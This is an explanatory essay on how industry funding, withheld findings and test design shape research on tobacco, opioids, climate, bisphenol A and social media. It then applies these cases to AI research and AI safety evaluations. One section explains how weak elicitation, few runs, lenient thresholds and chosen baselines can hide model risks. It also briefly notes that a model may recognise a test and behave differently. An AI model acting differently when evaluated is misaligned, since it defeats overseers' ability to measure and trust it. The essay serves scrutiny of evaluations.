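Funding research on unrelated topics is a weak warning sign, because many honest companies support general medical research. It is a stronger sign when the funder has promised to study its own product, as the cigarette companies had. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, left especially clear evidence because it ran two streams of grants. Between 1989 and 1993 it spent $11.2 million on projects reviewed by scientists and $4 million on projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives.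 Bero reports that 70 per cent of the projects in the scientists' stream examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two thirds of those in the executives' stream concerned second-hand smoke, and most of these measured people's exposure to it but not its effects on them. Six researchers funded by the centre testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's position. Anyone with a list of the projects and who approved each one could make this comparison without a leaked memo.

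### How industrial selection works

Industrial selection is harder to spot because nobody asks a scientist to do anything differently. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* recounts an example from the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner. Arrhythmias, or irregular heart rhythms, often precede heart attacks, so in the 1970s researchers began testing drugs that suppress them. Some researchers counted deaths, while others measured only whether the arrhythmia stopped. Drug companies gave the second group much more money. That group correctly reported that the drugs stopped arrhythmia, and doctors began prescribing them. It took years for other studies to make clear that the drugs increased mortality, and more than 100,000 patients may have died as a result.

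This does not prove that the companies meant to mislead anyone. Measuring a heart rhythm is quicker and cheaper than waiting for deaths, so an honest sponsor might have funded the same work and done the same damage.

In 2017, Holman and Bruner published a formal model in which a company funds laboratories whose methods favour its interests, and those methods become more common. Weatherall and colleagues explain that the money has such a large effect because the favoured scientists can publish more, run bigger studies and train more students, who later produce similar results.

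In a simplified version with invented numbers, 50 laboratories measure heart rhythm, 50 count deaths, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then pays to double the output of the heart-rhythm laboratories, which raises their share of the field's papers from half to two thirds (200 of 300 a year). As laboratory heads retire, existing laboratories supply the replacements in proportion to how much they publish. After one complete turnover, two thirds of the laboratories measure heart rhythm. The share rises to four fifths after the second turnover and eight ninths after the third. If the company is still paying by then, the heart-rhythm laboratories publish 16 of every 17 papers, even though no scientist has changed their mind or their method.

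Real fields are less orderly. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) studies risk-taking by scientists using a related model that replaces one laboratory at a time. Chance determines which one closes, and a successful laboratory is more likely to supply the successor. Luck can therefore slow or reverse the drift in a small field, but a steady advantage will usually outweigh it in a large one.

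Industrial selection also helps clarify a dispute about sugar research. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that a sugar industry foundation had paid Harvard doctors in the 1960s to write a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and emphasised fat. Two years later, the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied that this was normal science. They pointed out that the Harvard doctors already blamed fat, and that John Yudkin, the leading critic of sugar, took money from the dairy and egg industries. These are fair points against a charge of bribery, but they do not rule out industrial selection, which works by funding people who already agree with the funder. Yudkin's funding suggests that more than one industry funded research this way.

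### How genuine results can mislead

Selective sharing can cost even less, because other people pay for the research. In 1954 the tobacco companies' committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies' later newsletter ran a story headed "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", according to the public health researcher David Michaels, whose account the National Academies published.

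To find out when this could work, Weatherall and colleagues simulated a network of honest scientists and a propagandist who never falsifies a result. The simulation runs like this:

1. Scientists know that an old treatment works half the time. A new one is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in it.
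2. In every round, scientists who favour the new treatment try it on a fixed number of cases. The rest stay with the old one and learn nothing new.
3. Scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and adjust their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The run ends when all of them are more than 99 per cent sure of the new treatment or all have given up on it.
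4. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist reads every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

In many runs, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment had a larger advantage, and when each study was bigger. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more stray results to choose from.

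Weatherall and colleagues describe the average effect as a tug of war:

confidence after a round = confidence before × pull of the scientists × pull of the propagandist

The scientists' pull is always greater than 1, and the propagandist's is always less than 1. If the product of the two is below 1, policymakers lose confidence in the better treatment with every round, so a long scientific debate helps the propagandist. If it is above 1, the propagandist can only delay policymakers in accepting the better treatment.

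Small studies help the propagandist because their results are more often wrong by chance. Suppose a treatment really succeeds 60 per cent of the time. In about 17 per cent of studies with 10 cases, it will succeed less than half the time. With 100 cases, that will happen in only about 1.7 per cent of studies.

Suppose that a funder can pay for 1,000 cases and wants the treatment to look bad. A single study of 1,000 cases has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a misleading result. Ten studies of 100 have about a 16 per cent chance of producing at least one. A hundred studies of 10 should produce about 17, and the funder can publish those and withhold the other 83. On average, the 17 published studies will show a success rate of about 36 per cent.

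These results can quickly convince a trusting reader. If the treatment must work either 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with four successes and six failures therefore divides the odds by 2.25. After five such studies, a reader who began at 50 per cent will put the chance of the higher rate below 2 per cent, even though no one has fabricated data or made a calculation error.

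In the simulations, Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist with a fixed budget always did best by funding the smallest possible studies. They also argue that sharing other people's results often works better than paying for new ones, since it costs less and arouses less suspicion. But honest teams run small studies too, usually because they cannot afford big ones, so small size alone is a poor warning sign. A better sign is a funder who pays for many small studies and reports only a few.

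The model's policymakers are unusually trusting. They treat the propagandist's selection of studies as a fair sample, whereas a sensible official might ask how many other studies there were. As a defence, Weatherall and colleagues suggest discounting filtered evidence, though they warn that some reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources can leave people permanently polarised. The model shows that a propagandist can mislead policymakers without fraud, but the researchers accept that it cannot prove what delayed action on smoking, and they rely on the historical record for that.

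Malice isn't necessary either. In another version, a journalist always reports one result from each side. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the results.

Opioid companies relied heavily on a few papers. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of documents from lawsuits and found 3,666 that mentioned at least one of just 15 scientific articles. People had used these articles to support five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive and that no dose is too high. One was a one-paragraph letter from 1980 about hospital patients. Another, a report on a single patient, introduced "pseudoaddiction", the idea that someone who seems addicted may really need more of the drug. Some companies did more than share articles selectively.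 Purdue, for example, gave its sales staff a template letter that misdescribed the 1980 study. The 3,666 documents include some from outside the industry and some that only list an article among their references, so the total measures how far the articles spread, not how many doctors they persuaded. By 2014 a network of clinicians treating homeless people was recommending that its members rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder, so some well-meaning people had come to believe the idea.

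### Whether funding predicts results

In a 1998 study, which Bero's later chapter summarises, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They had predicted that reviews finding no harm would tend to be of poor quality, lack peer review and have authors with tobacco ties. They scored each review's quality, recorded its topic, year, peer-review status and industry ties, and used a regression to separate these factors. Only industry ties predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high for reviews whose authors had tobacco ties (95 per cent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

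An odds ratio of 88 compares odds, and the corresponding ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 10 per cent of independent reviews found no harm, for example, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 88.4 gives tobacco-linked reviews odds of nearly 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent, which is about nine times as high. The bottom of the interval would still give about 65 per cent, so the association is very strong.

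The study is less informative about why industry ties and conclusions were linked. Bero concludes that ties influenced the conclusions regardless of quality, but the confidence interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality could have had a large effect in either direction. The companies may also have recruited authors who already thought passive smoking was harmless. The regression cannot distinguish this industrial selection from pressure on authors.

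Drug research shows the same tendency. Goldacre (2013), in *Trial sans Error*, calls the higher rate of positive results in industry-funded trials one of the best-documented findings in research about research. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that industry trials matched other trials on how they assigned patients to treatments and followed them up, and were better at keeping people unaware of who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that standard quality checks could not explain the industry bias.

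Companies might fund trials of drugs they expect to work, which would produce more positive results without biasing any trial. That explanation is less convincing for the tobacco reviews, whose authors were all assessing the same hazard. Both cases suggest that a reader who checks only a study's methods can miss the effect of its funding.

### Company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla studied 267 tenure-track computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked published CVs for money from 14 large technology companies. Among the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77, or 52 per cent, had received a grant or award from these companies. Funding was known for 33 of the 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020, and 19 of those 33, or 58 per cent, had received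 company money directly. If graduate funding and past jobs also count, the figure rises to 32 of 33, or 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it includes internships and leaves out 16 people whose ties were unknown. Counting all 49 people, the share with ties could be from 65 to 98 per cent, and the share with direct funding from 39 to 71 per cent. There is also no sign that the companies singled out ethicists, since 58 per cent of AI researchers in general had direct funding. The data come from four elite universities and predate the recent boom. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove intent and do not question individual researchers' integrity. They documented widespread conflicts of interest, but not what effect these had on anyone's findings.

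*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that distraction research has already reached social media. It cites a Facebook study which argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than the company's algorithm was. It also notes that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as warning labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. This conduct is documented, but its purpose is less clear, because users do contribute to polarisation and a company that wanted to reduce misinformation might well test labels. A chatbot company could similarly fund sound research on its users' loneliness while nobody studied how the chatbot's design affected them.

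The table lists an innocent practice that each kind of funding resembles, and what an outsider could check in AI research.

| Practice | Innocent practice it resembles | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned contrarian work | Paying someone to repeat a doubtful experiment | Who chose the question and the design, and who could stop publication |
| Industrial selection | Funding people with a good record | Whether grantees already favoured the funder's view, and whether equally qualified critics were turned down |
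| Selective sharing | Citing a few examples in a short document | How the share of reassuring results compares with the share in the whole literature |
| Distraction research | Studying several causes of a problem | How much of the money goes to studying the product itself |

A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge a grant programme from outside. In December 2025 the company announced up to $2 million for research on AI safety and well-being, with grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for work on AI and mental health. A week earlier, its lawyers had denied that it was to blame for a California teenager's death. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, call the programme "grantwashing", meaning a small, well-publicised gift to research that cannot succeed because the company withholds the money and data it needs. They note that the median research project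 grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI's entire fund would pay for about three such grants.

They are most persuasive about data. Records of how distressed people use ChatGPT would probably help researchers more than a larger grant, and only OpenAI can supply them. They also make a good point about trust. In their own research, grieving families who blamed a technology company refused to talk to scientists who took its money.

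Matias and Epps go too far in saying such underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. A few thousand dollars can pay for interviews or a pilot study, and small studies are useful if researchers publish all of them and others can pool the results. The sampling example suggests that the real danger is reporting only some of them. Matias and Epps offer no evidence that OpenAI plans to do that, and they leave open whether its leaders intend to create confusion about the science. The size of the grants is documented, but their resemblance to tobacco funding doesn't establish such an intent.

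There is also a reasonable case for taking the money, since AI products are changing quickly, someone has to study them, and it seems fair that the companies should pay. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) finds nothing wrong with industry funding an area of research if the terms protect academic freedom. It recommends that companies fund organisations instead of named individuals, and that universities stop treating industry grants as a measure of performance. Universities could also counteract industrial selection by moving discretionary money towards topics that industry is unlikely to support. Matias and Epps propose that AI firms commit 3 to 5 per cent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science, following the Human Genome Project, whose leaders set aside a similar share for ethical, legal and social questions. They therefore disagree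 with OpenAI about the amount and conditions of company funding.

### Testing whether funding changes AI findings

Counts of grants and past jobs cannot show whether company money changes what researchers conclude about AI risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw their evidence on funding and results from research on drugs, tobacco and soft drinks. An AI version of Barnes and Bero's study would have to start with a narrow question, such as whether chatbots worsen users' delusions, and a list of every study on it, including unpublished ones.

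The analysis would also need a fuller record of funding than most papers provide. Free computing, early access to a model and the hope of a job can matter as much as a grant. The record should also include money from foundations that worry about AI, because they can be selective in the same way by backing people who already expect a catastrophe. Someone who does not know the funder should then classify each conclusion. The analysis would have to allow for the model version, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had and the size of the study, since a finding about last year's model may be wrong about this year's for reasons unrelated to money.

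Sample size would be a problem. If 40 per cent of independent studies and 60 per cent of company-funded ones were reassuring, researchers would need about 100 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. There may not be that many comparable studies on a narrow question about AI. Truly independent ones may be even rarer, because a researcher who takes no money may still need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

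Comparing researchers' views before and after a grant would help to distinguish influence from industrial selection. If they became more reassuring after receiving the grant, the money may have influenced them. If they were already more reassuring than their colleagues, the funder probably selected them for it, or at least selected people like them.

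## Withholding findings and designing tests that reassure

A company that studies its own product doesn't need to fund sympathetic scientists. It can keep unwelcome results private or choose tests that are unlikely to produce them. Honest companies leave results unpublished too, because they abandon projects or protect their users' privacy, and they also have to choose one test design among many.

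### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

From at least 1977, scientists at the oil company Exxon warned its executives that burning fossil fuels could dangerously warm the planet. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate those scientists' forecasts were. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers they searched, 12 contained temperature forecasts: seven memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. These gave 16 projections, 12 of them from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners.

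A good climate model can still give a bad forecast if emissions turn out differently from what its builders assumed. Supran and colleagues therefore compared each projection with later temperatures in two ways. One was simply the warming per decade. The other allowed for emissions by working out how much warming would go with a doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in heating effect

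The heating effect is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models from roughly the same period.

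Forecasts can turn out right by luck, so the uncertainty in Exxon's projections is better evidence of what the company knew at the time than their accuracy is. That uncertainty was about 21 per cent either way, compared with 16 per cent for independent projections, and was small enough to rule out zero warming.

In public the company's leaders sounded much less sure. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate models as "completely unproven". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C. In documents from 1979 to 1985, company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect,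 but in 2004 the company still said that uncertainties limited its ability to judge the human role.

Exxon says in its defence that it published its research. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that company spokesman Todd Spitler said the work led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, and that Exxon's understanding developed along with everyone else's. Ed Garvey, who worked on climate science there in the late 1970s, said the company never tried to steer his team. This is a good answer to the charge that Exxon buried climate science, since anyone could read five of the 12 documents containing forecasts. But it doesn't explain why Exxon's executives told the public something different from what its scientists had published.

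That contradiction is documented conduct, and there is also evidence of intent. The position set out for the company in a 1988 internal memo was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The quoted line doesn't explain why, though an oil company had an obvious reason to do so.

In 2017, a law firm that represents opponents of the oil companies in court paid Oreskes, one of the critics, for 3.5 hours of consulting. Exxon has called this a "blatant conflict of interest". The study discloses the payment, which matters less here than it might elsewhere because the projections and temperature records are public and anyone can compare them.

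### Unpublished research at Meta and OpenAI

Unlike an oil company, which has to decide to study the climate, a social media company records what its users do as part of running the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it may therefore come across harms without looking for them. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revealed extensive internal research, including work on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. In one internal comparison, content close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, and 3.3 per cent of what other teenagers saw.

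That comparison doesn't prove that Instagram caused the problems, because unhappy teenagers may seek out such posts. To find out, outside researchers would need to know what each teenager saw. Meta is now sharing data on teenage users with four laboratories through the Center for Open Science, which promotes transparent research, but the laboratories aren't allowed to request the posts those users saw. Even well-run studies could therefore miss harm from particular kinds of post.

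Four Meta employees later gave the US Congress documents about children using the company's virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Privacy is a plausible reason to remove a child's name or answers but a poor reason to remove a researcher's conclusion, and outsiders would need the earlier drafts to know which was removed. It is documented that Meta had unpublished research, but the critics' account of why Meta withheld or altered it rests on the word of insiders, which the company disputes.

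The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as how many jobs AI might replace. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left in September after writing to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control.

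OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work, which covered possible disruption as well as benefits. Expansion doesn't answer the complaint, since a bigger team can be just as selective. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that they should discuss hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world is expected to "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that researchers should offer remedies along with bad news, or that bad news should wait until there is a remedy.

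Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to publish. Cunningham's account deserves some weight because he saw how the team worked, but people who resign in frustration are not neutral witnesses. Until somebody produces such a study or records of a decision about one, the alleged withholding only resembles the earlier cases. A list of the projects the team began and the ones it published would help confirm or refute the allegation.

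### Bisphenol A and the insensitive rat

Companies can publish every result and still produce a reassuring literature if their tests were unlikely to find anything. For example, some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A used insensitive rats. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. Industry funded only 11 of them, according to vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, but that is enough to make chance an implausible explanation for the difference in results between industry-funded studies and the others.

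Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) report in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the rats were insensitive to ethinylestradiol, an oestrogen used in many contraceptive pills. They responded only to doses of at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, more than 100 times what a woman on the pill takes.

Researchers can check whether an experiment is able to detect an effect by including a positive control, an extra group of animals that receives a substance known to cause that effect. If that group doesn't respond either, the experiment has failed. *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) argues that nobody can interpret a finding of "no effect" without a positive control. Myers and colleagues say that the positive control did nothing in two industry-funded studies, and that neither article disclosed this.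 An American government panel later rejected both studies as unusable.

Those studies had followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules that American regulators began introducing in 1978 because of misconduct at commercial testing laboratories. The rules cover areas such as record keeping, equipment and animal care. They make it harder to fake a result, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still use a type of rat unsuited to the test.

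Rochelle Tyl directed some of the criticised research, including the main rat study. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009), she replies that rats from the same source had responded to oestrogen in another of her experiments, and that official guidelines don't require a positive control. She adds that the failed controls in the other two studies used a low dose of a drug that vom Saal had recommended, and that nobody had reproduced the effect he expected from it. Her critics' studies were often small. An influential one had six or seven males per group, and bigger studies had failed to confirm its result. A study funded by Japan's health ministry also found no effect at low doses.

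The Japanese study is Tyl's best evidence, because it reached a null result without industry money. Her point about the rats is weaker, because their response to a dose of roughly 180 to 200 micrograms per kilogram a day doesn't show that they would respond to a small one. But vom Saal was also defending his own findings, so both sides had a stake in the outcome.

The choice of rat is documented, but habit could explain it, since toxicologists commonly used the strain. Tyl's studies were the basis for the European safety limits of 2007 and 2015. In its 2023 *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the European Food Safety Authority suggested that a lack of studies designed to detect low-dose effects may have partly contributed to the controversy. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) were still calling for agreed criteria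 on which studies should count.

### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to study the political effects of Facebook and Instagram with 17 outside academics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the academics set a condition at the start that they would publish whatever they found without interference.

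Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched more than 500 hours of their meetings as an independent observer. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that they were not a model for future work because the academics had only "independence by permission". The academics chose the methods and interpreted the results, but they never held the raw data on individual users, and Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also ruled out experiments with newly invented features. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood the answer to be no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used such data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

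Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the papers on the experiments first. They had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the academics had good reason to agree. As a result, the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not the problem.

The academics' own summary was fairly careful. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (CSMaP, 2023), from the New York University centre that one of the project's leaders co-directs, reported that algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing them did not sway the political attitudes of consenting participants. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went further. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social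 Media* (2023), he wrote that the findings added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, though few people claim that they do so alone. Wagner, some of the researchers and officials at the journal *Science* objected, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Clegg also wrote that the team had recorded its plans in advance so that people could check that Meta "didn't hide any of the results". Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that Meta had quietly introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election. The measures reduced such content during the study, but the papers did not disclose them, so reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

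The comparison fits best with an experiment that tested Facebook's usual algorithm against a simpler feed. If the usual algorithm was temporarily showing less harmful content than normal, it would look better in the experiment than it normally was. The results could still be valid for those weeks, because the researchers assigned people to the two feeds at random. Facebook also had an innocent reason to restrict harmful content around a tense election. The measures are documented, and there is no evidence that they were intended to distort the research, but readers needed to know about them.

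Another dispute concerns an experiment in which votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 1.5 per cent of the time if leaving had no effect. That is well below the usual 5 per cent cut-off, but the researchers had measured many outcomes, which makes flukes more likely. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the cut-off. The researchers therefore converted the p-values into q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms among all results at least that strong. The q-value for the fall in Trump votes was 0.076, so they reported the effect as not significant.

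Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, and the academics had the final say on methods. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers had been less strict when they looked for benefits. An internal study of well-being accepted p-values up to 0.1, and studies that credited Facebook with raising voter turnout used the ordinary 5 per cent cut-off without correction, which the Trump result would have passed. The difference may be legitimate, since a study with one main outcome needs no correction, and a change in votes is not necessarily a harm. But a q-value of 0.076 is weak evidence for an effect, not evidence of no effect. A company that applies the stricter rule only to possible harms will tend to find fewer of them.

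### Four ways an AI test can find no evidence of risk

AI developers have the same freedom to choose what they measure, and they disclose less than outsiders need. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that AI companies have become less and less open about the results of their safety research. She also notes that standard tests simplify the world, much as a laboratory cage simplifies a mouse's environment. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't show that any developer has rigged a safety test, but an example with invented numbers can show how a developer could do so.

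Suppose a system card reports "no evidence" that a new model can break into company networks, but the model would succeed in 20 per cent of attempts if given good tools, plenty of time and carefully worded instructions.

The testers might use weak elicitation, meaning that they put too little effort into drawing out what the model can do. With basic tools and a short time limit, the success rate might fall to 4 per cent. Weak elicitation is the equivalent of the insensitive rat. A positive control would help here too. The testers could have a human expert attempt the task with the same tools to check that it is possible. In a test for bad behaviour, they could include a model deliberately trained to misbehave and see whether the test detects it.

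A developer might also run few trials. If the model succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts, there is a 66 per cent chance that ten attempts will all fail, and the developer could truthfully report that the model never got in. A criminal who used the model for 100 attempts would have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A lenient threshold would make this effort unnecessary. If the developer has said it will act only when a model succeeds more than half the time, even the true rate of 20 per cent counts as a pass. That might be reasonable if each failure got the attacker caught, but not if attackers can easily keep trying.

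Finally, the developer might pick a favourable baseline, the result against which it compares the model. Suppose that beginners break in 10 per cent of the time with a search engine, 18 per cent with last year's model and 20 per cent with the new one. The new model adds 2 percentage points over last year's model and 10 over a search engine. Both figures are correct, and the first is the right one for deciding what this release would change. But if every system card uses only the previous model as its baseline, the danger can grow a great deal over several releases without any single release appearing to add much.

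These choices can reinforce one another. Suppose a trial has 20 people in each group, and two succeed with a search engine while six succeed with the model. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but the p-value is about 0.24, so the developer could report no significant difference.

Honest teams make all four choices, often because long tests and human volunteers are expensive. Somebody who wants an alarming result can make the opposite choices by coaching the model elaborately, setting a very low threshold, comparing the model with people who have no internet access, and publicising the most alarming of many runs. Readers should therefore ask the same questions about an alarming result as about a reassuring one.

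### What no failures in 100 runs means

Tests for bad behaviour often look for something rare, so a perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score over *n* runs, statisticians set the chance of that score to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. The answer, known as the rule of three, is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 100 runs more than a third of the time.

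At a failure rate of 3 per cent, a model that does a million similar tasks a day would fail 30,000 times daily. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Even this is optimistic if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 100 runs consist of ten situations repeated ten times each, and the model either always fails in a given situation or never does. The testers then have only ten independent observations, and as many as 26 per cent of situations could cause a failure. The rule also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, and more runs won't help if it recognises the test.

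### What outsiders can see

A good system card lets readers check much of this themselves. The table separates what a careful reader can find in public from what could be found only in the developer's records.

| Practice | What outsiders can see | What needs internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Resignations; public claims that contradict published research; a regular test that vanishes from later reports | Which studies staff began, what they found and who stopped publication |
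| Weak elicitation | The tools, time and instructions, if reported; better results from outsiders on the released model | Whether staff had a stronger set-up and left it out |
| Few trials | The number of runs and the margin of error | Whether staff ran more and reported only some |
| Lenient threshold | The threshold, and any change since the last release | Whether staff set it after seeing the scores |
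| Favourable baseline | The comparison the developer chose | Which other comparisons it tried |

Missing information is a weak warning sign. A developer that reports no failures without giving the number of runs has left out something easy to include. It may have a good reason to keep the details of a hacking or weapons test private, but the number of runs would rarely help an attacker.

Outsiders have the most trouble seeing how many attempts came before the published one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper in which Facebook employees reported that one of the company's measures had reduced hate speech, but know of no paper from the company about a measure that failed. Outsiders can't tell whether that measure was Facebook's first attempt or the first that worked. AI developers can likewise try several versions of a safety test, or of a model they plan to enter on a public leaderboard,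 before deciding what to report. Registering a test beforehand helps only if the developer hasn't already run it in private.

Once a model is public, outsiders can repeat a test with more effort and more runs. If they regularly find dangerous abilities that the system card missed, the developer's testing was too weak, whatever the reason. Misses that nearly always make the model look safer than it is are a stronger warning sign, because careless testing should sometimes err the other way. However, weak elicitation naturally underestimates a model's abilities, so this pattern shows that the tests were biased, but not necessarily on purpose. Outsiders also can't repeat tests on a model that the developer uses only internally, unless the developer gives an embedded evaluator access.

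## Demanding more proof before acting

When an unwelcome finding becomes public, a company can accept the data and still argue that a government needs more evidence before acting. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and the standard of proof determines how much is needed. A drug company must show that a new medicine works before selling it, but a furniture maker can sell a chair until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

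People shift the burden of proof when they demand more evidence of harm than the consequences of a mistake justify, or more than they expect for claims that suit them. An ordinary request for evidence can use the same words, but the person making it is asking for information that could change the decision and accepts it when it arrives.

### "Sound science" and the rule of two

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. Philip Morris then tried to change what counted as proof. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz's analysis of company documents. They found that Philip Morris had hired public relations firms to help set up The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, designed to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists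 and policymakers. The campaign called for "sound science" and dismissed research on second-hand smoke as "junk science". Philip Morris also recruited other industries and hid its own role.

In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", a set of standards first proposed by American chemical manufacturers. Bero reports that under the company's version, policymakers were to disregard any relative risk below 2. A relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who are not. Legg and colleagues put the relative risks from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. Research confirming those figures could never have met the standard, however good it was.

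The rule of two has a legitimate basis. Other differences between two groups can easily produce a small relative risk, for example if smokers' spouses also eat badly, so careful epidemiologists check small risks harder. A relative risk of 2 also matters in court, because above that point the exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people. But a government considering a smoking ban needs to know how many lives the ban would save. Suppose that 1,000 in every 100,000 unexposed people die of heart disease. A relative risk of 1.3 adds 300 deaths per 100,000 exposed people. If another disease kills only one in 100,000 unexposed people, a relative risk of 5 adds four. Officials following the rule would consider only the second disease, although the exposure adds far more deaths from the first.

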